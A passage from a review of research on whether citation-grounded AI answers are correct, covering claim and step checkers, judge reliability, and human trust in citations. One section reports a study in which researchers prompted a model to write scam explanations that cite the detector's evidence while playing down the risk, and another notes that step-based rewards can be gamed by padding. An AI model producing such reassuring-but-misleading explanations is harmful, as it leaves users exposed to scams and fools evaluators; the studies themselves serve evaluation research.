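Grounded diagnoses were right 98 percent of the time and ungrounded ones 67 percent. That gap comes entirely from the difference between one hard fault and three easier ones, so it does not establish the positive link that Chauhan did not find. Because the analyses of each fault were either all grounded or all ungrounded, the study cannot show whether grounded diagnoses of the same fault are right more often than ungrounded ones. The grading also relied on text patterns, and 19 of the 100 analyses changed score when the researchers widened one pattern after the main run.

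### Larger studies

A much larger study did find a positive link between groundedness and correctness, at the level of single claims. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, tested eight RAG systems on 4,162 questions in ten domains and checked each claim against both the retrieved text and a reference answer. For the best system, their averages imply that about 65 percent of claims supported by the retrieved text were correct, compared with 20 percent of unsupported ones. Across all eight systems, the ranges were 55 to 66 percent and 11 to 28 percent. A claim counted as correct only if the reference answer supported it, so a true detail missing from the reference counted as wrong.

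The link almost disappears when one compares whole systems, with a correlation of only about 0.09 across the eight. GPT-4 with keyword search had the lowest groundedness, 87.9 percent, but the second-highest share of correct claims, 61.0 percent. Ru and colleagues also had people compare 280 pairs of answers. Existing groundedness metrics correlated with people's judgments of correctness at only 0.08 to 0.21, while two human annotators' judgments correlated at 0.64. Groundedness may therefore help find weak claims within an answer but still be a poor way to choose between systems.

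In one newer comparison the two measures even pointed in opposite directions. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, ran four systems on 47 scientific questions. Their ranking on groundedness was the exact reverse of their ranking on coverage of key facts:

| System | Groundedness | Coverage of key facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with evidence filtering and citation repair | 0.784 | 0.152 |
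| Gemma 4 with ordinary retrieval | 0.741 | 0.210 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.559 | 0.308 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.553 | 0.443 |

Michaels and Johnson infer that the two stronger models answered mostly from memory. That is plausible, but those models received the full text of ten documents, while Gemma 4 received selected passages. Also, a single language model judged groundedness. The filtered version of Gemma 4 sometimes declined to answer, which lowers coverage. Its gain in citation support over ordinary retrieval was not statistically significant.

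*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about long PDFs and required them to mark the part of the page that supports each answer. The results were mixed on whether better evidence goes with more accurate answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus had nearly identical answer scores, 86.1 and 85.9 out of 100, but they scored 76.0 and 17.5 on a measure that requires both a correct answer and good evidence. Imprecisely drawn boxes explained at most 5 percent of failures on this measure. However, once evidence quality passed about 30 out of 100, answers tended to be more accurate where the evidence was better. Giving four models only the relevant pages also raised their answer scores by 2 to 5 points, which suggests that finding the right evidence helps a model answer.

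Improving either groundedness or correctness may do little for the other. In *DuSE-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.1 gave accurate answers 12.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1-mini, but its score for citing the right sources was only 0.7 points higher. In *RAGentA* (2025), a more elaborate retrieval system raised groundedness by 10.7 percent on 500 questions, but correctness by only 1.1 percent.

The formula at the start of this section helps explain why the studies disagree. If a model knows little about a subject, its unsupported claims will often be false, so support helps predict whether a claim is correct. A stronger model may be right without support, which narrows the gap in accuracy between supported and unsupported claims. Multiple-choice questions may narrow it further. Most of the studies with positive results used older or smaller models, which fits this explanation, but none of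 them tested it by varying only the model's knowledge.

The reliability of the sources matters too. Fadeeva and colleagues tested how well a groundedness score alone could pick out false answers from small models, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is ideal. The result was 0.21 with Llama 3B on short questions, and −0.03 when they rewrote half the retrieved passages to contain false facts. Their own method did better in both tests by also using signs of the model's confidence, such as how much its answers to a repeated question varied.

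How well a check detects incorrect answers also depends on the type of question. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana (2025) tested several checkers on six datasets. Most beat chance on some datasets, but some barely did on others. Vectara's HHEM, which measures consistency with the retrieved text, was of little use on questions that require counting or arithmetic. The two methods that helped on these questions both used a general language model to assess confidence in the answer itself.

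### When a correct answer still fails the reader

Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a true statement should not count as a hallucination just because the retrieved text does not support it. That is reasonable for someone who only needs the right answer, and for them, blocking 15 correct answers to stop one wrong one would do more harm than good. But a reader who must verify the answer cannot tell which of those 16 is wrong. None of the cited pages, as the auditor saw them, settles the question, so the reader would have to search the rest of the paper. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* notes that users of such systems often care more about being able to verify an answer than about correctness alone.

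In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) take the stricter view that a missing page or an invented fact makes an answer unverifiable even if it is correct. They had people mark the pages, regions and facts needed to answer 1,124 questions about long documents. Among GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29 percent came with a complete chain of evidence, 52 percent with a partly reliable one and 19 percent with a completely unreliable one. These figures show how often correct answers are hard to verify, but *DocScope* does not give the same breakdown for wrong answers, so we cannot tell from it whether good evidence predicts correctness.

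If an answer must be both correct and supported to count, Chauhan's system scores 22/41 on multiple choice whether or not the audit blocks anything. Blocking lowers plain accuracy from 0.902 to 0.537, but it does not lower this stricter score, because the 15 correct but unsupported answers never earned credit. It does withhold answers that readers could have used as leads. The system could instead show these answers with a warning that the cited pages do not support them, so readers know what to check, or search again for a better citation.

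The citation matters even when the advice is right. Suppose the assistant correctly advises against stopping drug A for the patient with the recent stent, but cites the excerpt about bleeding risk. A doctor who opens that excerpt will find a reason to stop the drug.

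## Checking each step of the reasoning against the sources

A correct answer with a correct citation can still rest on a bad argument, because a model often needs several steps to get from its sources to a conclusion. The usual groundedness score averages over separate claims, so it does not show where the argument went wrong. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) labeled every step of a model's reasoning trace, the reasoning it writes before its answer.

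Under this rule, a step passes if the supplied sources state everything in it or if it follows from them. If one passage names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, a step may combine the two facts. A step fails if it contradicts the sources or adds something they do not support, even if the addition is true. The rule does not test whether the reasoning trace reflects how the model actually reached its answer.

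### Errors of evidence and errors of inference

To find out how reasoning steps fail, Pham and colleagues had a language model describe the fault in each of more than 30,000 bad steps. A program grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers merged the groups into eight types of error, four in handling evidence and four in inference.

| Group | Type of error | What the source states | What the step states |
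|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Unsupported claim | Nothing about where the director Mario Bava died | He died in Rome, since his film is Italian and another passage mentions an embassy there |
| Evidence | Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Evidence | Confusion | Finland and the Netherlands have different words for a type of college | Both use the Dutch word |
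| Evidence | Neglect | The Circus Maximus dates from the Old Kingdom era | The sources do not mention when it was built |
| Inference | Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
| Inference | Overreaching | Almost all advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
| Inference | Broken rule | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
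| Inference | Misread argument | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |

The two groups of errors overlap. Sending Berto to Canada contradicts an explicit statement, so it could equally count as an evidence error. Pham and colleagues used the evidence types only for questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the inference types only for questions from logic exams, because at least 97 percent of the errors in each dataset fell into one group. An explanation built from medical or legal excerpts can contain both kinds of error, so its checker would need both lists.

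In the explanation about drug A, the two steps on bleeding risk pass, but the step "stop drug A" fails. A strict claim-level checker would also reject this advice. Labeling the failure as an inference error helps show how to fix it, because more evidence about bleeding would not supply the missing premise.

An older benchmark, REVEAL, separates facts from logic more clearly. For *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had people label 3,360 steps from 1,002 model answers by whether each step introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. The annotators checked facts against Wikipedia passages and inferences assuming the facts were right. One answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more. The inference passes even though the figure for Texas is wrong. Another answer has the same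 flaw as the advice on drug A. It states that a black widow is a spider and that peaches are a fruit, and concludes that a black widow would have a use for peaches.

In REVEAL, 77.3 percent of answers had at least one factual step without full support, and 18.5 percent had a logically incorrect step. This fourfold difference may not hold for retrieval systems, because the models answered from memory and the researchers searched for evidence afterwards, looking at no more than three paragraphs per step. When Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 of the unsupported steps, only 19 were false. The models also date from 2023 or earlier. In GRACE, the models received the sources and were told to use nothing else, so an unsupported step cannot result from a later search missing the evidence.

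### Right answers after bad steps

Ten models, eight of them open with 7 to 35 billion parameters, wrote about 160,000 reasoning traces for questions from four datasets. Pham and colleagues first removed more than half of the logic questions, mainly those that could not be answered from the passage alone, such as which new fact would weaken an argument. Three language models then judged every step, and all three agreed on 79.2 percent of the steps.

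GRACE's test set comes from traces on which the judges disagreed. It has 437 traces with 2,044 steps. Two people labeled each step, and a fifth annotator settled disputes. The two labelers' agreement on whether a step passes was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is high for deliberately difficult material. REVEAL's annotators reached only 0.49 on facts and 0.46 on logic by a similar measure. GRACE's annotators were trained in its error types and could set aside traces they considered unsuitable, which may account for part of the difference.

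Of the traces with at least one bad step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer, so a right answer is poor evidence that every step was good, at least in cases that are hard to judge. Because the researchers selected for disagreement, neither this figure nor the share of bad steps (29 to 49 percent, depending on the dataset) describes ordinary model output. Measuring how much a bad step lowers the chance of a right answer would also require the share of right answers among traces whose steps all pass.

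In one example, a model was asked for the main airport of the city where a footballer's team is based. It said that the team comes from Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly named Stockholm Arlanda Airport. The fact about Bromma is true but appears in none of the passages, so a reader could not have confirmed the answer from them.

The other example used the principle that it is fraud to sell an item you know to be defective while telling the buyer it is sound. A man had sold a bicycle with bad brakes while "knowing very little about its condition". The model first wrote that this fitted the principle. In the next step it corrected itself, writing that knowing little about a bicycle is different from knowing that it is defective, and it then chose the right answer. A rule that every step must pass would reject this trace for its bad first step, although the final argument is sound.

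### How well programs find bad steps

Pham and colleagues gave several models the sources, the whole trace and the list of error types, and asked them to label each step. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the two datasets in each group. The last row is a baseline calculated for a checker that flags every step, assuming F1 measures how well a checker finds bad steps.

| Checker | Evidence questions | Logic questions |
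|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 8B after training on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 |
| Flagging every step | 63.4 | 46.3 |

The strongest models do much better than the baseline but are far from reliable. A checker with equal precision and recall and an F1 of 80 would miss one bad step in five, and one in five of its flags would be a false alarm. Without training, the small Qwen model does worse than flagging everything. Qwen and Gemma models also served as the judges whose disagreements determined which traces entered the test, so the test may be unusually hard for those families.

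Naming the type of error is harder than noticing one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.1 at naming the type, and GPT-5.4 scored 58.4. The list of error types also helps with detection. Without it, Gemma's average score for finding bad steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8.

In REVEAL, checkers had more trouble with logic than with facts. Google's PaLM 2, the best of them on logic, scored 85.9 on whether a passage supports a step and 77.6 on whether a step follows from earlier ones. GPT-3 scored 81.4 and 59.4. The general models tended to accept steps as logically correct, which is dangerous for an argument like the one about drug A. In GRACE, GPT-5.4 also scores lower on the logic questions, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher. Part of any drop occurs because the logic questions contain fewer bad steps, and F1 tends to fall when there are fewer to find. The baseline's F1 falls too.

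REVEAL also offers a reason to check steps one by one. GPT-3 scored 35.6 when it gave a single verdict on a whole chain of reasoning and 71.9 when the researchers combined its verdicts on individual steps. The same change raised PaLM 2's score from 61.9 to 76.4. GRACE instead compared labeling all the steps in one pass with labeling them in separate passes, and found that neither was consistently better.

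### Valid steps with missing citations

A valid step can fail a citation check because the writer did not cite everything it depends on. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) found that people often leave out citations this way. They checked P-FOLIO, a collection of logic problems with human-written derivations in which each step names the premises or earlier steps it relies on.

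The researchers used a language model to translate each step's conclusion into formal logic, then tested it with a program called a solver. The solver checks whether the cited premises and the negation of the conclusion could all be true together. If they can't, the premises entail the conclusion.

Of the 1,305 steps that the solver tested, 230 did not follow from their cited premises. When Ansari and Liza gave the solver all the original premises of each problem, 191 of the 230 did follow. In one of these, the first premise is that Heinrich Schmidt was a German politician, and the second is that he sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. The derivation concludes that some German politician sat in both, but cites only the second premise, which does not include that he was German or a politician.

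The researchers examined the other 39 steps by hand and attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's own formulas. In one of the human errors, the writer started from the premise that a Harry Styles song is not a piece of classical music that Max listens to and that dates from the 12th century, and concluded that the song is not from the 12th century. The conclusion is surely true, but it doesn't follow from the premise, which only rules out the song having all of those properties at once.

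So most of the steps that failed the citation check were sound, and confirmed reasoning errors made up less than 2 percent of all the steps tested. These rates come from a filtered set of textbook-like problems. The researchers dropped 354 problems because the published formulas did not entail the published answer, and they could not translate 143 steps. Even so, the two-stage check would suit retrieval-grounded explanations. If a claim fails against its cited excerpt but passes against all the excerpts together, the explanation needs another citation. If it fails both checks, the claim is in doubt.

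GRACE's rule tests each step against all the supplied sources, so it covers only the second stage. A trace could pass at every step even if each step cited the wrong excerpt.

### Using step checks to improve answers

Step labels can also be used to train models. Pham and colleagues trained three small Qwen models with reinforcement learning. Some runs rewarded only the final answer, while others also rewarded the share of steps that a checker passed.

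Rewarding only the answers improved them but could make the reasoning worse. For the smallest model, the answer score on the evidence questions rose from 17.7 to 39.1, while the share of reasoning steps that passed fell from 67.7 to 63.6 percent. With the step reward, the answer score was 40.1 and 74.6 percent of steps passed. For the largest model, the step reward raised the answer score from 60.2 to 63.5 and the share of passing steps from 76.1 to 79.1 percent.

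The gains in answers are the firmer result because the researchers scored the answers against known ones. Qwen and Gemma models judged whether each reasoning step passed, and models from the same two families had labeled the checker's training data, so the trained models may partly have learned what such judges accept. A reward based on the share of good steps also favors padding the reasoning with easy ones, as does a reward based on any average over claims.

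*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) checks the reasoning earlier, while the model is still writing. The answering model produces one small step at a time, each stating a single relation between two things. A separate 8-billion-parameter verifier checks each step against the passages before the answering model continues. If a step fails, the verifier returns the type of error, a diagnosis and advice on what to do next. In one case, the answering model placed Canada's Lake Eden in New York because another passage described a place there called Eden. The verifier caught the mistake and pointed to the right passage.

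Across five small and medium-sized models and 3,000 questions, average accuracy rose from 76.7 to 85.6 percent. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2 percent. One question required the 1900 population of Arizona's second-largest city, Tucson, which the passages gave as 7,531. A self-checking model chose Phoenix instead, found no figure for it in the passages, then followed its own advice to use outside sources and answered 10,611.

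About 64 percent of the errors SAFE flagged were procedural, such as repeating an earlier step or wandering off topic, so its gain does not come only from catching unsupported steps. The advice also helped more than the diagnosis, with one model reaching 85.5 percent with the advice alone and 81.9 percent with the diagnosis alone. The verifier was trained on questions from the same three benchmarks, so its advice may draw on knowledge of how such questions work. Stronger answering models gained less, about 3 percentage points on 300 questions.

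The system in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, 2026) discards its earlier reasoning to avoid bad steps. It collects passages, then gives only the question and the collected text to a fresh call of the same model, which writes the answer. In one example, a competing method had found the passages that identify a medieval earl's mother and her sister, but it named the mother as his aunt in all five attempts. The fresh call named the aunt correctly. Across three benchmarks and two models, the system scored 10.6 to 29.1 points higher on answer overlap than a method that checks its own steps, and it used about a seventh as many model calls. This is a way to keep an early mistake out of the answer with few model calls, but it doesn't check the final inference.

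### The omitted excerpt

Whether step checking catches the missing advice about stents depends on what the checker sees and what the explanation concludes. A GRACE checker sees all the sources, including the warning in excerpt 3 that patients with a recent stent should not stop drug A. "Stop drug A" conflicts with that warning for this patient, and GRACE's "broken rule" type explicitly includes overlooked exceptions. A competent checker should therefore fail the step for this reason too.

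The checker catches the omission only because the conclusion contradicts the excerpt. If the explanation ended with the more cautious claim that "stopping drug A would lower the risk of bleeding", every step could pass, because that claim follows well enough from excerpt 1. The reader would still have a reason to stop the drug and no warning about the stent. GRACE's "neglect" type applies when a step wrongly states that information is missing or loses track of a change, so it does not cover an explanation that never mentions stents.

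REVEAL's logic check would be easier to fool because it tests an inference only against the question and the earlier steps. If the explanation also cited general guidance that, before an operation, patients should stop any drug that raises bleeding risk, "stop drug A" would follow. Excerpt 3 would not affect the result because no step mentions it.

Rechecking against all the premises would not solve this either. In classical logic, adding a premise never invalidates a deduction, so "stop drug A" would still follow from the general guidance after excerpt 3 was added. But the excerpts would now contradict each other for this patient, and any conclusion follows from contradictory premises. Ansari and Liza first test the cited premises for contradictions, to avoid passing steps for this reason. Running that test on all the excerpts would expose the conflict if they were translated into logic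 correctly.

Language models are poor at noticing omissions when nothing in the text points to them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using AI-style clinical notes and the consultations they record. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 0.50. Eight judge designs achieved rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions and taking votes did not raise detection to a usable level. The paper's lead author works for the evaluation company Composo.

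Giving the judge something concrete to look for worked better. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. They tested two versions, and both missed most of the notes with omissions. One flagged 24.6 percent of those notes and 2.7 percent of complete ones. The other, which did everything in a single prompt, flagged 36.9 percent and 6.2 percent.

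The same procedure could work for retrieval-grounded explanations if the checker asked a different question. A clinical note should record most of what matters in a consultation, but an explanation can properly ignore many of the excerpts a search returns. The checker would therefore need to ask whether each excerpt counts against the conclusion. That may be easier than finding a gap in a note, because the checker can compare each excerpt with the conclusion. The display that Chu and colleagues tested shows readers the result of such a search by marking contradicting sentences as well as supporting ones. The highlights in that test came from human labels, so a tool that relied on a model's labels would probably help less.

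None of these checks can use an excerpt that the search never returned. Kwon and colleagues tried a version of SAFE for missing evidence, removing one necessary passage from each question and training the verifier to detect the gap and write a search query. Accuracy was 44.9 percent with the incomplete passages and 85.8 percent after the extra search. But these questions need a chain of facts, so a missing fact leaves a visible gap. An argument from bleeding risk to stopping drug A looks complete even without the stent advice. To search for that advice, a verifier would have to start from the patient's history and check whether the stent changes the advice to stop drug A.

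## Scam warnings that cite the evidence and play down the risk

An explanation can include the decisive evidence and still mislead by playing it down. Suppose the medical assistant quoted the warning that patients with a recent stent should not stop drug A, but added that this is standard wording and rarely matters. The patient would be no safer than if the assistant had left the warning out. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of failure in explanations of scam warnings.

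### The same words as a warning and as reassurance

An and colleagues trained a classifier to detect scams among emails, text messages and social media posts. Its F1 score, averaged over scams and legitimate messages, was 0.94. A second method estimated how much each word contributed to the classification, and the system marked the ten most influential. A language model, GPT-5.2, then received the message and the marked words and wrote an explanation.

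In one example, a message tells the recipient that their bank account "has been suspended" and that they must update their information immediately to avoid a lock. The marked words include "suspended" and "update". One explanation treats these words as signs of a scam, because phishing messages commonly use urgency and verification requests to get people's financial details. The other cites the same words but suggests that the message "may reflect a routine banking security procedure", since banks often suspend accounts to prevent fraud.

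To produce the reassuring version, An and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to keep the references to the marked words but weaken the warning, then read the results to confirm that it had done so. They used only scams that the classifier had caught, so every reassuring explanation undercut a correct warning. They suggest that deployed systems might produce similar explanations because of overcautious training or a tendency to reassure users, but they did not measure how often this happens.

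Models do misread security evidence without being told to, but the known errors tend to overstate the risk. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models computer logs from 51 scenarios, some with attacks and some without. The models often reported harmless activity as an attack, apparently because they treated unusual names or a high volume of activity as suspicious. Their explanations of real attacks were fairly accurate.

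### Ratings from two models and 28 people

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the nine explanations in each condition from 1 to 5 on grounding, helpfulness, clarity, appropriateness and reasoning. The 28 human raters came from university mailing lists and online channels, and each rated nine explanations on the same scales. No human or model rater was given the list of marked words.

To summarize the results, An and colleagues defined a "grounding-illusion gap":

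gap = grounding − (helpfulness + appropriateness + reasoning) / 3

For GPT-5.4's ratings of the misleading explanations, this is 3.44 − (1.00 + 1.22 + 2.33) / 3, or 1.92. They published the gap only for misleading explanations, but their ratings allow the same calculation for the accurate ones. All the explanations in this table cite the marked words:

| Rater | Explanation | Grounding | Helpfulness | Appropriateness | Reasoning | Gap |
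|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Accurate | 5.00 | 4.89 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 | Misleading | 3.44 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accurate | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Misleading | 4.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| People | Accurate | 3.89 | 4.27 | 4.14 | 3.92 | −0.22 |
| People | Misleading | 3.66 | 3.00 | 3.22 | 3.14 | 0.54 |

The gap is close to zero for accurate explanations and larger for misleading ones with all three kinds of rater. Asking GPT-5.2 for a more supportive or more analytical tone made little difference. An and colleagues conclude that explanations can still look grounded after their meaning has changed, and that automated judges may therefore overestimate how reliable they are.

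### A wide gap can come from a good judge

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The grounding question was only whether the explanation refers to specific cues in the message. The reassuring explanation of the bank message does, so it deserves a high grounding rating. The helpfulness question was how well the explanation helps the user understand why the message is risky, so one that plays down the risk should be rated low.

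A perfect judge would therefore give a misleading explanation 5 for grounding and 1 for everything else, which is the largest possible gap, 4. A judge who was completely fooled would give it 5 for everything, leaving no gap. So the larger gaps for GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not show that they were easier to fool than people. GPT-5.4 gave all nine misleading explanations the lowest helpfulness rating. Gemini's average and spread are only possible if it rated eight explanations, giving seven of them a 1 and the other a 5, so it may have been fooled once.

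GPT-5.4's grounding rating also fell, from 5.00 to 3.44, although the misleading explanations still cited the marked words. Its low rating of the reasoning may have affected its grounding rating, or the misleading explanations may have cited fewer cues. Differences between the messages could also have contributed, because An and colleagues describe assigning nine messages to the accurate versions and a different nine to the misleading ones.

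The explanations that GPT-5.2 wrote without the list of marked words raise another difficulty. If citing the detector's evidence makes a misleading explanation look grounded, then misleading explanations written without that evidence should look less grounded. With both model judges, the opposite happened:

| Rater | Misleading explanation written | Grounding | Helpfulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
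| GPT-5.4 | With the marked words | 3.44 | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | Without them | 4.89 | 3.89 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | With the marked words | 4.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Without them | 5.00 | 4.22 | 0.67 |
| People | With the marked words | 3.66 | 3.00 | 0.54 |
| People | Without them | 3.03 | 2.68 | 0.06 |

GPT-5.2 could still read the message, so it could quote suspicious phrases without the detector's help. That explains how these explanations could score well on grounding, but not why the judges found them helpful. Perhaps the judges were fooled, since people gave the same explanations the lowest helpfulness rating of any group. Or GPT-5.2 may have softened the warning less when it had no list of words to explain away. Gemini gave these explanations 5.00 for reasoning but only 1.67 for clarity, an odd combination that would fit text that lists the warning signs and then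 contradicts itself. In either case the gap is a poor guide, because it is smallest where the judges are most likely to have been fooled.

The human ratings fit An and colleagues' account better. People rated misleading explanations 0.63 points higher on grounding when the explanations cited the marked words, although An and colleagues don't report testing this comparison. For accurate explanations, citing the marked words made almost no difference (3.89 with them, 3.96 without).

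Among people who rated both accurate and misleading explanations that cited the marked words, the misleading ones scored 1.41 points lower on helpfulness (95 percent interval 0.72 to 2.10 lower) and 0.39 points lower on grounding (0.94 lower to 0.16 higher). The grounding interval includes a drop of almost a full point, and its width implies that only about 22 people contributed to the comparison. The smaller, statistically insignificant drop in grounding is therefore weak evidence for An and colleagues' view that perceived grounding is resilient. They have firmer evidence that people rated the misleading explanations half a point higher on grounding than on reasoning, while the two ratings were nearly equal for accurate explanations.

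These results show that a rating for citing evidence can stay fairly high when the explanation uses that evidence to play down the risk. They do not show that the explanations reassured anyone, because raters learned from the questions that the message was risky, and nobody asked them whether they would have updated their account information. A real recipient would not have been told about the risk and might be easier to mislead.

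### From marked words to retrieved excerpts

The evidence in this study came from a detector rather than a document search, which limits how far the findings apply to retrieval-grounded explanations. An excerpt makes a statement that can support a claim, but a marked word such as "suspended" doesn't state anything by itself. The grounding ratings therefore measured whether an explanation mentions the evidence, which is a weaker test than groundedness.

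A strict entailment checker given only the scam message would reject the claim that banks often suspend accounts to prevent fraud, because the message does not state it. The claim that the message "may reflect" a routine procedure is harder to judge, because little could contradict it. A checker that penalizes only contradictions, as DeepEval's does by default, would probably pass both claims.

Retrieval could make the reassuring explanation harder to detect. Suppose the search returned a bank's help page saying that the bank sometimes suspends accounts after suspicious activity. The claim about common practice would then be true, fully grounded and correctly cited, but the explanation would still mislead, because a real bank's procedures are no evidence that this message came from a bank. Similarly, an assistant could cite the excerpt on drug A's bleeding risk and then a leaflet that describes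 minor bleeding as common and harmless. Both claims would pass a groundedness check, but together they would understate the risk for someone about to have an operation.

Some security tools already combine the two kinds of evidence. In *CyberRAG* (Blefari, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), classifiers identify the type of attack on a website and a language model retrieves documents to explain it. A judge based on GPT-4 gave the system's explanations up to 4.9 out of 5, and security analysts found its reports clear, well structured and actionable in 93 percent of cases. These ratings are encouraging, but a clear explanation can still be misleading. GPT-5.4 gave An and colleagues' misleading explanations 4.11 for clarity when they cited the marked words.

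### Trust in answers with irrelevant or invented citations

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether citations make readers trust an answer more. In their preregistered experiment, 4,927 US adults read AI-generated answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. Adding reference links raised trust and made people more willing to share the answer. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones did.

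Because Li and Aral assigned the links at random, the links must have caused the increase. When they analyzed the nine queries separately, the increase was statistically significant for only three: inflation policy, jobs replaced by AI, and civilian oversight of the police. The increase was larger among people with less education.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to relevant web pages, while others saw pages chosen at random from those cited for earlier participants' questions. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, although less than relevant ones did.

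Li and Aral's participants trusted invalid links no less than valid ones, while Ding and colleagues' participants trusted random links less than relevant ones. This may be because a random link often leads to a page on an obviously different subject, while an invented link can look plausible until someone opens it.

People choosing between two answers also seem to prefer the one with more citations, even when the extra citations are irrelevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed users' choices between search-equipped models and found that preference for an answer rose almost as much with the number of irrelevant citations as with the number of supporting ones (regression coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These are correlations, so some other feature of answers with many citations could explain part of the preference.

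How often a chatbot cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8 percent of its responses and answered 85.0 percent of questions correctly, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7 percent of its responses and answered 93.7 percent correctly.

Specialists seem less easily impressed by citations. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions. The researchers, who could open the cited papers, were slightly less likely to choose the answer with more citations (3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of difference) and slightly more likely to choose the one with a wider variety of sources (1.8 points). Four model judges, which could not open the papers,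 favored variety more strongly (5.2 to 7.5 points). The choices came from the platform described in *SciArena* (2025), which also found that researchers preferred relevant citations that supported the attached text. Expertise may not be the only reason for the contrast, because scientific questions differ from everyday ones.

The largest recent experiment found that source icons and confidence labels had only small effects on the general public's trust in chatbot answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer. Some answers came with source icons, some with a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, and some with neither. Participants initially trusted answers with source icons more than those with confidence percentages, but not significantly more than those with neither. Once participants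 learned whether the answer was correct, the icons and labels no longer affected their trust.

Source icons in a screenshot may be too slight a cue to have much effect, and nobody could click on them. More troubling, people rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale. One incorrect answer recommended a starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, that was five times the correct one.

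### How often readers open the sources

Citations can protect only readers who look at them, and few do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. On search pages with a Google AI-generated summary, people clicked a source cited in the summary about 1 percent of the time and an ordinary search result 8 percent of the time. On pages without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15 percent of the time.

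The 1 percent figure probably undercounts checking, because Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page a person visited and only the first three sources in each summary. Many searches also don't matter enough for anyone to check the answer.

People checked citations more often in experiments, but still rarely. Ding and colleagues' participants checked a citation for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8 percent, and checking meant only hovering over the citation to see the web address. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students still clicked on at most about 12 percent of references, and they rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5 on average.

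People describe themselves as more careful than the browsing data suggests. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7 percent said they verify answers some of the time, 3.9 percent said never, and 1.4 percent said always. These results do not necessarily conflict with the browsing data, since a person who checks one answer in a hundred also verifies some of the time.

### What checking does to trust

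People who checked a citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment trusted the answer less. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people who already doubted the answer may have been more likely to check. Ding and colleagues favor the second explanation, but their experiment cannot rule out either because participants chose whether to check. People who checked random citations gave the answers an average trust rating of 7.55 out of 10, which was not statistically significantly different from the 7.73 average for answers without citations.

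Li and Aral found a similar tension. Reference links led people to click more and spend more time on the answers, as a designer would hope, but people who trusted the answers more spent less time evaluating them.

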